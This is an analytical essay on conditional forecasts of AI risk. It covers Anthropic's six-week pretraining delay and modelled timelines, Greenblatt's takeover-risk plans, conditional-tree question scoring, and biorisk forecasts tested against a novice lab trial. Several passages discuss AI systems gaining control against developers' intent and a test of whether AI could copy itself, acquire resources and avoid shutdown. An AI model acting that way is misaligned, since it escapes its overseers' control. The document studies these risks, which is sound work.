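The problem gets worse when such an event becomes the condition in another forecast. Suppose the institute had asked for the risk of catastrophe if a government restricts a release by the end of 2026. The June directive would meet that condition in the ordinary sense of the words, but not under the stricter official criterion. A headline could describe both versions as "if governments restrict AI", but a careful forecaster should give a lower risk for the strict one. To stop a model before launch, a government needs people who can examine it in advance and the legal power to hold it back, whereas the June directive showed only that a government could cut off foreign customers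 in a hurry.

### A six-week delay and its modelled effect

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to safety projects.

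Amodei does not regard this as a pause in AI development. In the essay that announced it, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, and argues for slowing down instead. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he says the company wanted time to improve the quality of its alignment and the security around its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

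The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and writes scenarios about it, published a much smaller estimate the next day. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The number comes from a simulation of how AI research speeds itself up. Computing power grows about 180% a year, regardless of how well AI is doing. AI systems acquire better "research taste", meaning judgement about which experiments are worth running and what to make of the results. Their taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Better taste speeds up research, which produces better AI, so the gains compound. The project tracks when AI reaches certain levels, including one where it does research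 as well as the best humans and fully automates AI research and development, and a higher one where it can do nearly all white-collar work. The project's median forecast for the higher level is July 2027. A policy's effect is how much it shifts those dates. Because the inputs are uncertain, Lifland reports a median over a wide spread of results.

In this case the policy probably changes so little because it delays only one training run, by six weeks, while research and development continue. During the delay, Anthropic's researchers can still invent algorithms and improve existing models through post-training, the later stages that teach a model to solve problems and follow instructions. Larsen and his co-authors think it plausible that post-training alone could turn current pretrained models into an AI researcher at the level of the best humans. If so, the date of reaching that level does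 not depend on the next pretraining run.

In the same simulation, a waiting period between finishing a model and using it for AI research has much larger effects. Amodei proposed a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days and committed Anthropic to 14 days as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the project's model separately to estimate how long these waits would delay superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability.

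| Measure | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | | | 126 days later |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | |
| Source | Lifland | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |

A 14-day wait delays superintelligence by more than 28 days, while postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by about two days. The wait has a larger effect because it applies to each new model, and the delays add up as AI takes over more of the research, whereas the postponement happens once. Even the wait has a limited effect, because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also generously assume that the rule took effect in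 January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement.

The simulation's starting dates are uncertain, which raises doubts about its difference of two or three days. *AI Takeoff* (2026), by ronbodkin, uses a similar model that splits research taste into two skills. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which AI can practise because the results come back quickly. The other is judging whether a good score reflects anything of real value, which is harder to check. When both skills improve at three standard deviations a year, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives in June 2027. When the second improves at only half a standard deviation a year, that AI arrives twenty months later, in February 2029. A difference between two runs of the same simulation is usually more reliable than the dates themselves, because errors in the starting point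 affect both runs. But if AI research does depend on slow human judgement, moving 100 researchers to other work might matter more than the simulation suggests.

The estimate of two or three days covers only timing, whereas Amodei's stated reasons for the delay were security and alignment. If each year of delay lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, as in the panel's rapid scenario, three days of delay alone would lower the risk by 2100 by less than a thousandth of a point. Any real benefit would have to come from what the staff did in those six weeks, from weights that became harder to steal, or from rival companies that followed the example. The simulation of dates leaves all of these out. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because "very substantial" describes the setback to a company in a close race and "2-3 days" describes the effect on when dangerous AI arrives.

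Anthropic's delay is at the mild end of what people mean by a pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes one version in which a company stops its frontier training runs and another in which it also stops small-scale capabilities research. In both, the company would resume if others did not pause in response, and would move staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. A forecast conditional on "a leading company pauses" covers all of these. The AI Futures Project's figure applies only to the mildest, and by itself provides very little information about the others.

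### Takeover risk by degree of coordination

A scenario can also specify how much effort people make to reduce risks, which brings the forecast closer to a policymaker's question. According to MIT Sloan, researchers gathered expert judgements on 24 kinds of AI risk between 2025 and 2030 in two scenarios. In one, governments and organisations continue on their current paths, and in the other, called pragmatic mitigation, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that even with these efforts, the experts gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm. Five stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power.

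These percentages are much higher than LEAP's 1% by 2030, but inequality and unemployment are also among the five, so "catastrophic" here can hardly mean the death of a tenth of humanity. Pragmatic mitigation makes clear who would have to act, unlike "slow progress", but it bundles many measures, so the study can't show which of them account for its effect.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt compares the risk of AI takeover at different degrees of coordination. For each of five plans, he estimates the risk that AI systems with goals their developers did not intend will gain control. Each plan requires less political will than the one before.

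| Plan | What it assumes | Time or resources for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation and a slow, controlled rise in AI capabilities | About 10 years |
| B | The US government secures a lead and uses it for safety | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company spends its lead on safety, then hands the work over to AI quickly and perhaps clumsily | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little support from its leaders | A limited share of computing power |
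| E | Almost no dedicated effort | Next to none |

His estimates run from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. The plans are more specific than "if progress is slow" because each one sets out who acts and roughly how long they have, so a critic can dispute a particular step. The 68-point gap doesn't measure the effect of a treaty alone, because Plans A and E differ in almost everything, including the time available, the money and computing power for safety, and how seriously the people in charge take the problem. Plan A assumes safety research as well as the ten years a treaty might provide.

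Greenblatt's estimates also show that a forecaster's general outlook can affect a forecast more than the condition does. His 7% chance of AI takeover with strong international cooperation is close to the median LEAP expert's 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, given rapid progress and no promise of cooperation. These outcomes overlap but are not the same. Even so, two people could agree that coordination cuts the risk by a factor of five or ten and disagree about whether the uncoordinated risk is 10% or 75%.

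Amodei's estimates of AI companies' leads suggest which of these plans are feasible. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which is at most the bottom of Plan B's range. He also says they are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, which is towards the low end of Plan C's range. Anthropic's six-week delay is shorter than the smallest lead Plan C assumes.

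How much that matters depends on how long it takes to make advanced AI safe, and Amodei and Lifland disagree about this. Amodei writes that, with the right choices, the risks can become "very small", and his September essay suggests that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and that international coordination is therefore probably necessary. A government acting alone might manage a slowdown of a year or two, perhaps with help from export controls that widen the lead, but a ten-year slowdown would require something like Plan A.

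The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its plans use the same letters as Greenblatt's and share some of his assumptions. According to the *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, in the project's Plan C a responsible company leads the field and is willing to make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months.

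Lifland's and Greenblatt's plans lead to different advice. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard for an international deal. If China proved determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Greenblatt considers the risk under each plan and how likely each plan is, and concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, through the leaders and staff of AI companies. A plan with a 7% risk is a less useful target if campaigners can do almost nothing to bring it about.

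## Conditional trees and the search for questions that would change minds

Neither the 2023 workshop nor the LEAP panel measured how much the answer to each of its questions would change a forecaster's view of AI risk. Even a careful forecast is of little use if it concerns a condition that would change nobody's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for better conditions from May 2022 to October 2023, and *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports what it found. A conditional tree starts with someone's probability for a distant outcome and branches on whether nearer events happen. Each path ends with the probability the person would give the outcome if events went that way.

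### From interviews to ratings

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. They then asked for an event by about 2030 that was at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot, and repeated the exercise for later dates, often 2050 and 2070. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. Of the 21 experts, 13 already put the risk above 10%.

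Most of the ideas were too vague to score, so the team turned them into 75 forecasting questions. One interviewee imagined a "warning shot" in which AI denies many people control over their own lives. The resulting question lists five events, any of which would count if it happened by 2030. In one, AI systems stop at least 5% of a liberal democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

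Eight superforecasters rated the questions. They had spent weeks debating AI risk with worried experts and still put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average. They first spent about one minute on each question. The researchers used these quick answers, and rankings by five colleagues who stood in for worried experts, to choose questions for a longer survey, in which the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each. The final comparison covered 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

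For each question, a forecaster gave the probability of extinction, P(D), the probability of the event, P(C), and the probability of extinction if the event happened, P(D | C). Nobody had to forecast the other branch, because the other three numbers determine it:

P(D | not C) = (P(D) − P(C) × P(D | C)) / P(not C).

This halves the number of conditional forecasts needed, but an error in any of the three numbers also distorts the fourth. The forecasters' first answers often implied that the event and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone, which is impossible. The survey software then asked them to revise.

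### The value of an answer

The value of information of a question is how far a forecaster expects its answer to move a forecast on something else. McCaslin and colleagues measure the movement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. For a forecast that moves from *p* to *q*, it is

K(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)),

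which is zero if the forecast stays put. The value of information is the average movement over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is:

VOI = P(C) × K(P(D | C), P(D)) + P(not C) × K(P(D | not C), P(D)).

This number is always tiny for a sceptic, because someone who is almost certain has little left to learn. To compare people fairly, the researchers divide it by the most the person could learn, which is the value of asking an oracle whether extinction will happen. With *p* = P(D), that maximum is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). The result, given as a percentage, is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the question would remove on average.

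Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1%, sees a 10% chance of a serious AI disaster, and would raise the risk to 5% if the disaster happened. The risk without a disaster must then be 0.56%. The movement is 0.0413 for a "yes" and 0.0012 for a "no", so the value of information is 0.1 × 0.0413 + 0.9 × 0.0012, or about 0.0052. The maximum is 0.0560, so the question scores 9.3% of that.

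Suppose the same forecaster sees a 10% chance of a treaty that would eliminate the risk. That question scores only 1.9%, because someone who already thinks extinction very unlikely learns little from hearing that it is impossible. For anyone who starts near zero, the highest-scoring questions are about events that would raise their estimate of the risk.

### Nine times as informative

Among questions with deadlines up to 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions with later deadlines, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The table shows some of the scores.

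| Question | Origin | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of voting, travel, their money or the like | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| By mid-2027, OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Popular | 0.28% |
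| By 2030, there is an AI arms race that nobody clearly wins | Interviews | 0.26% |
| By 2050, the United States restricts computing capacity | Popular | 0.13% |
| By 2028, a language model beats a top grandmaster at chess | Popular | 0.00% |

The ninefold figure somewhat overstates the value of the interviews. Popular questions are an easy benchmark because people choose questions that interest them, whether or not the answers bear on extinction. Most of the interview questions had also passed a filter, and the same eight superforecasters supplied many of the ratings used in it. The researchers included two questions at random from the bottom half of the interview set, and these scored 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the popular questions. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from the filtering. Ideas that take less work to gather might do as well. *The promise of conditional forecasting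 for parameterizing our models of the world* reports that judges in a small 2023 tournament, who did not know the source of each question, found questions from a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 more informative on average than those that people wrote.

The scores for individual questions are fragile. The question about AI shutting people out scored 3.55% almost entirely because of one forecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That answer scored 25% of the maximum. Had the forecaster written 1% instead of 10%, it would have scored 0.9%, and the group's average would have fallen to about 0.5%. By the forecaster's own estimate, there is a 99.5% chance that the event won't happen, in which case neither answer could be checked. The finding that interview questions score higher than popular ones is more robust, since the interview questions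 for 2030 still average about seven times the score of the popular ones without this question.

Eleven experts who were worried about AI also rated some of the questions. On average they put the risk of extinction at 17%, and the most informative question for them was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI by 2070. (An AGI is an AI with general abilities like a person's, and an aligned one reliably does what people intend.) The question scored 14.7% with the experts and 0.37% with the superforecasters, whose estimates of the risk fell slightly on average if no aligned AGI existed by then. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this to mean that nobody had built an AGI of any kind. The experts presumably pictured a world with dangerous AGI in it, so the two groups had different worlds in mind. Readers of the LEAP forecasts can similarly take slow progress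 to mean either a stall or a pause.

### The low score for compute restrictions

Someone sceptical of AI treaties could cite the 0.13% as evidence that limits on computing power hardly matter. The score can't support that, because it combines the chance of a restriction with the effect a restriction would have. A forecaster who starts with a 0.25% risk of extinction would produce a score of 0.13% with any of these sets of beliefs:

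| Chance of a restriction | Risk with it | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.22% | 0.28% |
| 5% | 0.12% | 0.26% |
| 5% | 0.41% | 0.24% |

In the second row, the risk is less than half as high with a restriction as without one, but a restriction probably won't happen. In the third, extinction is more likely with a restriction than without one because of a selection effect. The score is the same because it measures the size of a change, not its direction.

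Selection effects can lower the score further. In one version of the earlier invented example, coordination halved the risk but the two branches came out almost equal. A question about coordination would then score less than 0.01% of the maximum.

Only the superforecasters rated the question, and for them almost no protective measure could score well. A worried person's estimate has much more room to fall. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't, so the event would score about 5%. A treaty could be such an event, but the researchers did not ask the worried experts about compute restrictions.

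The question is also a poor stand-in for coordination. It covers any legal limit on the computing capacity available to a person or company anywhere in the United States, even one passed by a city council, but excludes rules that restrain AI by other means. The interviews did produce a question about real coordination, which asked whether, by 2050, an intergovernmental body with the United States and China as members would promote and verify standards for AI development, under leaders who understood the extinction risk. Another asked whether the two countries would cooperate little on AI. The longer survey included neither question.

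The top question, which scored 6.34%, gives a little indirect evidence. It asks about a disaster that kills more than a million people, followed by a response that a panel of experts judges to have cut the chance of a repeat within three years by less than 10%. Forecasters gave this combination a 6% chance, and on average would multiply their estimates of extinction risk by 23 if it happened, though one person's answer again accounts for most of the score. Failure to coordinate after a catastrophe is part of what would alarm them. The researchers would have had to ask about the same disaster followed by an effective response to measure how much that failure contributes.

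### Eight weeks of argument

The institute used the same measures to study why people disagree about AI risk. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposing sides of a dispute work together to find out what would settle it. According to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the journal *Risk Analysis* published a paper on the project in 2025, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

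Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven experts who were concerned about AI. They disagreed about the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Over eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

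Much of the change in the concerned group's forecasts had little to do with the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the greater attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Rosenberg and colleagues also list expectations of how well society will respond to dangerous AI among the main sources of disagreement between the groups, so part of the dispute about AI risk is about coordination.

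The participants proposed near-term questions that might bring the two sides together. The best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics had found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said a real demonstration would move them. The concerned participants would worry less if years went by without one. The researchers estimated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

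The gap narrowed by about one point, and the arithmetic leaves little room for more. A coherent forecaster's two branches average to the current forecast, so the forecaster cannot expect to move in a particular direction. Two people who agree on how likely each answer is should therefore expect the gap between them to stay the same on average, unless one answer would put the sceptic above the worried person. If the participants' numbers were coherent, the narrowing came from their different views of how likely METR was to find such abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute makes the related point in its summary that if a single question could settle most of a dispute, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

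*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* offers another explanation, which is that people build their views from different concepts. One person may see two questions as nearly the same because both depend on how competent institutions are, while another sees them as separate and vital. The article suggests that each side forecast on the other's tree to see whether they disagree about an event's probability or its importance.

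### Checks before and after 2030

The best available test of these ratings is whether the same people gave similar answers twice, and the results are mixed. For questions about 2050 and later, the superforecasters' scores from their one-minute answers and from the longer survey had a correlation of 0.99, though the match was much weaker on the lower-scoring questions. For questions about 2030, the correlation was 0.03. The forecaster whose answer on AI shutting people out scored 25% in the long survey had scored 1.8% in the quick one. The same person's score for a question about extinction-level pathogens fell from 43% to 1.2%, although the researchers had changed its wording in between.

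The small probabilities make this instability worse. Few people can tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.3% by introspection, yet the difference triples the starting point for every later calculation. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, one superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.1% to 0.4% and another's from 1% to 4.2%, although no question in the trees had reached its deadline. Most events in the survey would have moved the average superforecaster by a factor of less than three, so these two changed their minds more in a few months, for reasons outside the trees, than they had said most of those events would change them.

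Nobody yet knows whether the forecasters will update as they said they would, and McCaslin and colleagues note that there is little experimental evidence on how best to elicit conditional forecasts. They propose to survey the participants again once the 2030 questions have answers and compare their new forecasts with those implied by the trees. That would show whether people know what would change their minds, which is separate from whether their forecasts are right. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast the extinction question, four of the most informative indicators and the four conditional pairs that link them.

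## Biological risk forecasts before and after a randomised trial

Two linked studies of biological risk offer an early look at whether forecasters change their minds as they say they will. In both, forecasters estimated the chance of a deadly epidemic if AI reached a particular ability. Evidence about that ability arrived within months.

### What experts expected AI to add

From December 2024 to February 2025, Williams, Righetti and colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 78% of whom had doctorates, and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again under thirteen scenarios about what large language models (LLMs) could do. According to an outside review, *We don’t know how concerned experts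 are about engineered pandemics*, the sample was far less biased than that of an earlier survey, whose few respondents were all already worried about existential risk.

The median expert gave these annual risks:

| Supposition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
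| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

A risk of 0.3% a year means one such epidemic about every 330 years, and a risk of 1.5% means one about every 67 years. The generalists gave similar answers.

The first two figures are consistent only if the forecaster thought the virology result unlikely. If it had a 20% chance, the risk from cases where it happened would account for the whole 0.3% (0.2 × 1.5%), leaving no risk in cases where it didn't. The experts did think it unlikely, since the scenario placed the result in the first quarter of 2026 and most of them expected it after 2030.

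The second and third figures are harder to reconcile. A test score is at best a sign that AI could help someone make a virus, whereas in the influenza scenario AI has already helped half of all non-experts to do so. The influenza scenario should be more alarming, yet the median expert gave it a slightly lower risk. Perhaps some experts took the test score as a sign of AI that would help skilled people too. Or perhaps they were reacting to the general idea of dangerous AI and paid little attention to the details of each scenario.

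### Observing a safeguard or imposing one

The safeguard questions are the closest the study comes to coordination, because the measures would need several governments to act. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts assumed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus, then forecast how the risk would change with certain measures "being in place". The first measure was a requirement that the most advanced models be proprietary, so that the public could not download their weights, together with protection against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. The second was a requirement by major economies that companies selling synthetic DNA and similar material check their customers and orders. In the 50% scenario, the experts forecast that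 both measures together would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that AI had added.

The phrase "being in place" doesn't specify who introduced the safeguards or why, so the literal answer to the questions is P(D | C). But the design removes one large selection effect, because every forecast about safeguards assumes the same dangerous AI.

Some selection effects remain. Governments often tighten rules after an attack or a near miss, so worlds with screening would more often be ones where somebody had tried to cause an epidemic, which would raise the risk in them. But major economies that had all passed the same law would probably also be better at detecting outbreaks, which would lower it. Most forecasters probably just asked how many attacks the listed measures would stop. If so, the 0.4% is closer to an interventional estimate than the pause and slow-progress figures are.

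The 0.85-point estimate still assumes that the measures work more or less as described. A law requiring new models to be proprietary would not recall weights that people had already downloaded, and many companies could ignore a law requiring screening. Someone who multiplies the 0.85 points by the chance of passing such laws will therefore overestimate the value of the campaign, unless they also allow for weak enforcement.

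The safeguards also conflict with the scenario, because protection against jailbreaking is meant to prevent AI from enabling non-experts, and in the scenario AI has already enabled half of them. A forecaster could take "enabled" to mean what the models could do without restrictions, in which case better restrictions might remove much of the risk. A more literal forecaster would suppose that people had the ability despite any restrictions, and would credit screening with nearly all the improvement. Both could forecast 0.4% and still give opposite advice about which measure matters more.

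TIME reported the rise to 1.5% and then said that safeguards could bring the risk back to 0.4%, but the two figures come from different scenarios. The 0.4% is from the influenza scenario, which started from 1.25%. It is not a direct estimate of the risk with safeguards in a world where AI has only done well on a virology test.

### A condition met five years early

While the forecasters were answering, Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, was running the virology test on current AI models. In April 2025 his team reported that OpenAI's o3 could match a top group of virologists. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI had probably also met another of the scenarios, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats. The experts' median dates for most of the scenarios were between 2030 and 2040.

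TIME's headline was "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The reasoning seems sound, since the experts had said the risk would be 1.5% if AI passed the test, and AI had passed it. A coherent forecaster who learned only that AI had passed would raise their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%.

An expert who expected the result after 2030, and had to imagine it happening by early 2026, probably pictured a world in which AI as a whole had jumped ahead by several years. The result arrived in an otherwise ordinary April, when the same expert could also see what chatbots did well and badly. The expert could conclude that dangerous AI had come early, or that the test was easier than it looked and therefore a weaker sign of danger. In the second case, the 1.5% was the figure that needed correcting.

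The 0.3% baseline depended on the virology result being improbable, so once it happened, the forecasters had to raise the baseline or lower the conditional forecast to stay consistent. TIME assumed that the baseline would rise. The institute planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their estimates had gone up as they said they would. It does not appear to have published the results of such a survey, and the best available evidence comes from a study with another group of forecasters.

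### Predicting the Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial that could test whether AI that does well on exams also helps people in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, it randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups for eight weeks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could use both, including the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off. Some of the novices worked with o3, the model that had just matched the virologists. The main measure was the share of each group that completed three core tasks, which simulate part of the work of reconstructing a virus.

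*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted those shares before they knew the results. The trial team had made its own assumptions when deciding how many people to recruit.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
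| Virology experts, median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters, median | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Five of 76 people succeeded without AI, and four of 77 succeeded with it. The forecast of 12% success without AI may just have been unlucky, because a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. The error in the 27% forecast for people with AI is much harder to attribute to chance, because a true rate of 27% would produce four or fewer successes in only about one in a million trials.

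The trial is less informative about the ratio between the two groups' success rates. With so few successes, Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The forecasters' move from 12% to 27% multiplies the odds by 2.7. A later analysis, which pooled all five tasks in the trial, estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. For the three core tasks the estimate was 1.3, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35, which just includes the forecasters' ratio of 2.3. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish. The trial makes a large benefit from mid-2025 AI unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one.

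Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and virologists were furthest away despite knowing the most about the work. Perhaps people who find the tasks routine forget how hard they are for beginners. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small. The order of the three groups held in more than 75% of their random resamples of the data, which leaves a fair chance that another set of forecasters would have finished in a different order. The virologists did best at predicting the effect of AI. Their medians imply that AI multiplies success by 1.3, the same as the later estimate for the core tasks, so they misjudged the novices much more than the AI. Someone choosing forecasters for a policy question would want to know whether it calls for judging what novices can do or how much AI helps them.

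Forecasters of social-science experiments also often overestimate the effects of interventions. The error matters here because the forecasters' views of AI's usefulness presumably influenced their estimates of epidemic risk.

### What the forecasters did with the result

The 77 forecasters had also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or attack, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them learned the result of the trial and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

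It is harder to tell whether they responded as they had said they would. The institute asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, and to estimate the risk of an outbreak for several possible results.

| Success with AI in the imagined 2026 trial | Median risk of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

If the group without AI stayed at 5%, the middle row would mean that AI had made novices five times as likely to succeed. The forecasters thought this would slightly more than double the risk.

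The actual result, 5.2%, is almost the same as the first row. The forecasters put the risk in 2028 at 0.3% for the imagined trial and 0.2% after the real one. The forecast for the imagined trial should have been the lower of the two, because a failure by the newer models of 2026 would be better news about the risk in 2028 than a failure by the models of 2025. But the difference is only a tenth of a percentage point, too small to support a strong conclusion.

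A stricter comparison uses how the risk in the table changes with the trial result. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to succeed, and a result near that corresponds to a risk of 0.7% in the table. Learning that the actual figure was 5% should have cut the estimate by more than half. The median estimate fell by only a third, and 39 of the 65 people did not lower theirs.

That criticism holds only if the forecasters gave the figures in the table before they knew the result, and Parry and colleagues do not state in the text which survey the figures come from. If they come from the first survey, the forecasts were inconsistent from the start. The forecasters expected success rates in the twenties, or higher with newer models, so their overall estimate should have been near 0.7% instead of 0.3%. If the figures come from the second survey, they are consistent with the forecasters'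 other answers, because by then the median forecaster expected only 7% of novices to succeed in a 2026 repeat. But then they are not predictions of how anyone would react to the 2025 trial.

Some forecasters had good reasons not to change their forecasts. The question was about 2028, by which time AI would be much better than the models in the trial. Someone who mainly worried about an accident in a professional laboratory would learn little from a trial of novices, as would someone who had already expected AI to be of little help. Parry and colleagues note that forecasts of what novices could do fell much more than forecasts of an outbreak, as one would expect if novices are only one of several sources of the risk.

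In the second survey, the forecasters saw each other's answers as well as the trial result, and their estimates moved closer together. Some of the fall in the median may therefore have come from forecasters moving towards the group's view. Although the trial was randomised to isolate the effect of AI on novices, forecasters were not randomly assigned to hear its result, so the surveys cannot isolate how much the result changed their estimates.

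The median is sensitive to which forecasters are included. A quarter of them put the original risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold range. According to a footnote, 0.3% is the median for the 65 people who answered twice. A chart for all 77 shows 0.2%, but the main text gives 0.3% for the full group too. If the footnote is right, adding 12 people moves the median as much as the trial did. Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don’t know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". That 26 forecasts fell and nine rose is better evidence that the trial reassured people than the change in the median is.

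Parry and colleagues report group medians, which can hide large differences between individuals. If half the forecasters updated twice as much as they had said they would and the other half did not update at all, the group could still appear to have updated as predicted. Checking this would require comparing each forecaster's stated update with the one they made.

### Whether the fivefold rise appeared

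The first survey for the Active Site trial took place after AI had passed the virology test. It therefore gives a rough check on the earlier experts' forecast that passing would raise the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%.

| | Safeguards study | Active Site survey |
|---|---|---|
| Time | December 2024 to February 2025 | August 2025 or later |
| Forecasters behind the median | 46 experts | 47 experts and 30 superforecasters |
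| Outcome in 2028 | More than 100,000 deaths | At least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage |
| AI known to match top virologists | No | Yes |
| Median risk | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The later forecasts did not show the predicted rise. Three-quarters of the later forecasters put the risk at 1% or less, below the 1.5% that the median expert in the earlier study had predicted. The later survey also defined the outcome more broadly, since an outbreak could count for its cost alone, which should have raised its estimates.

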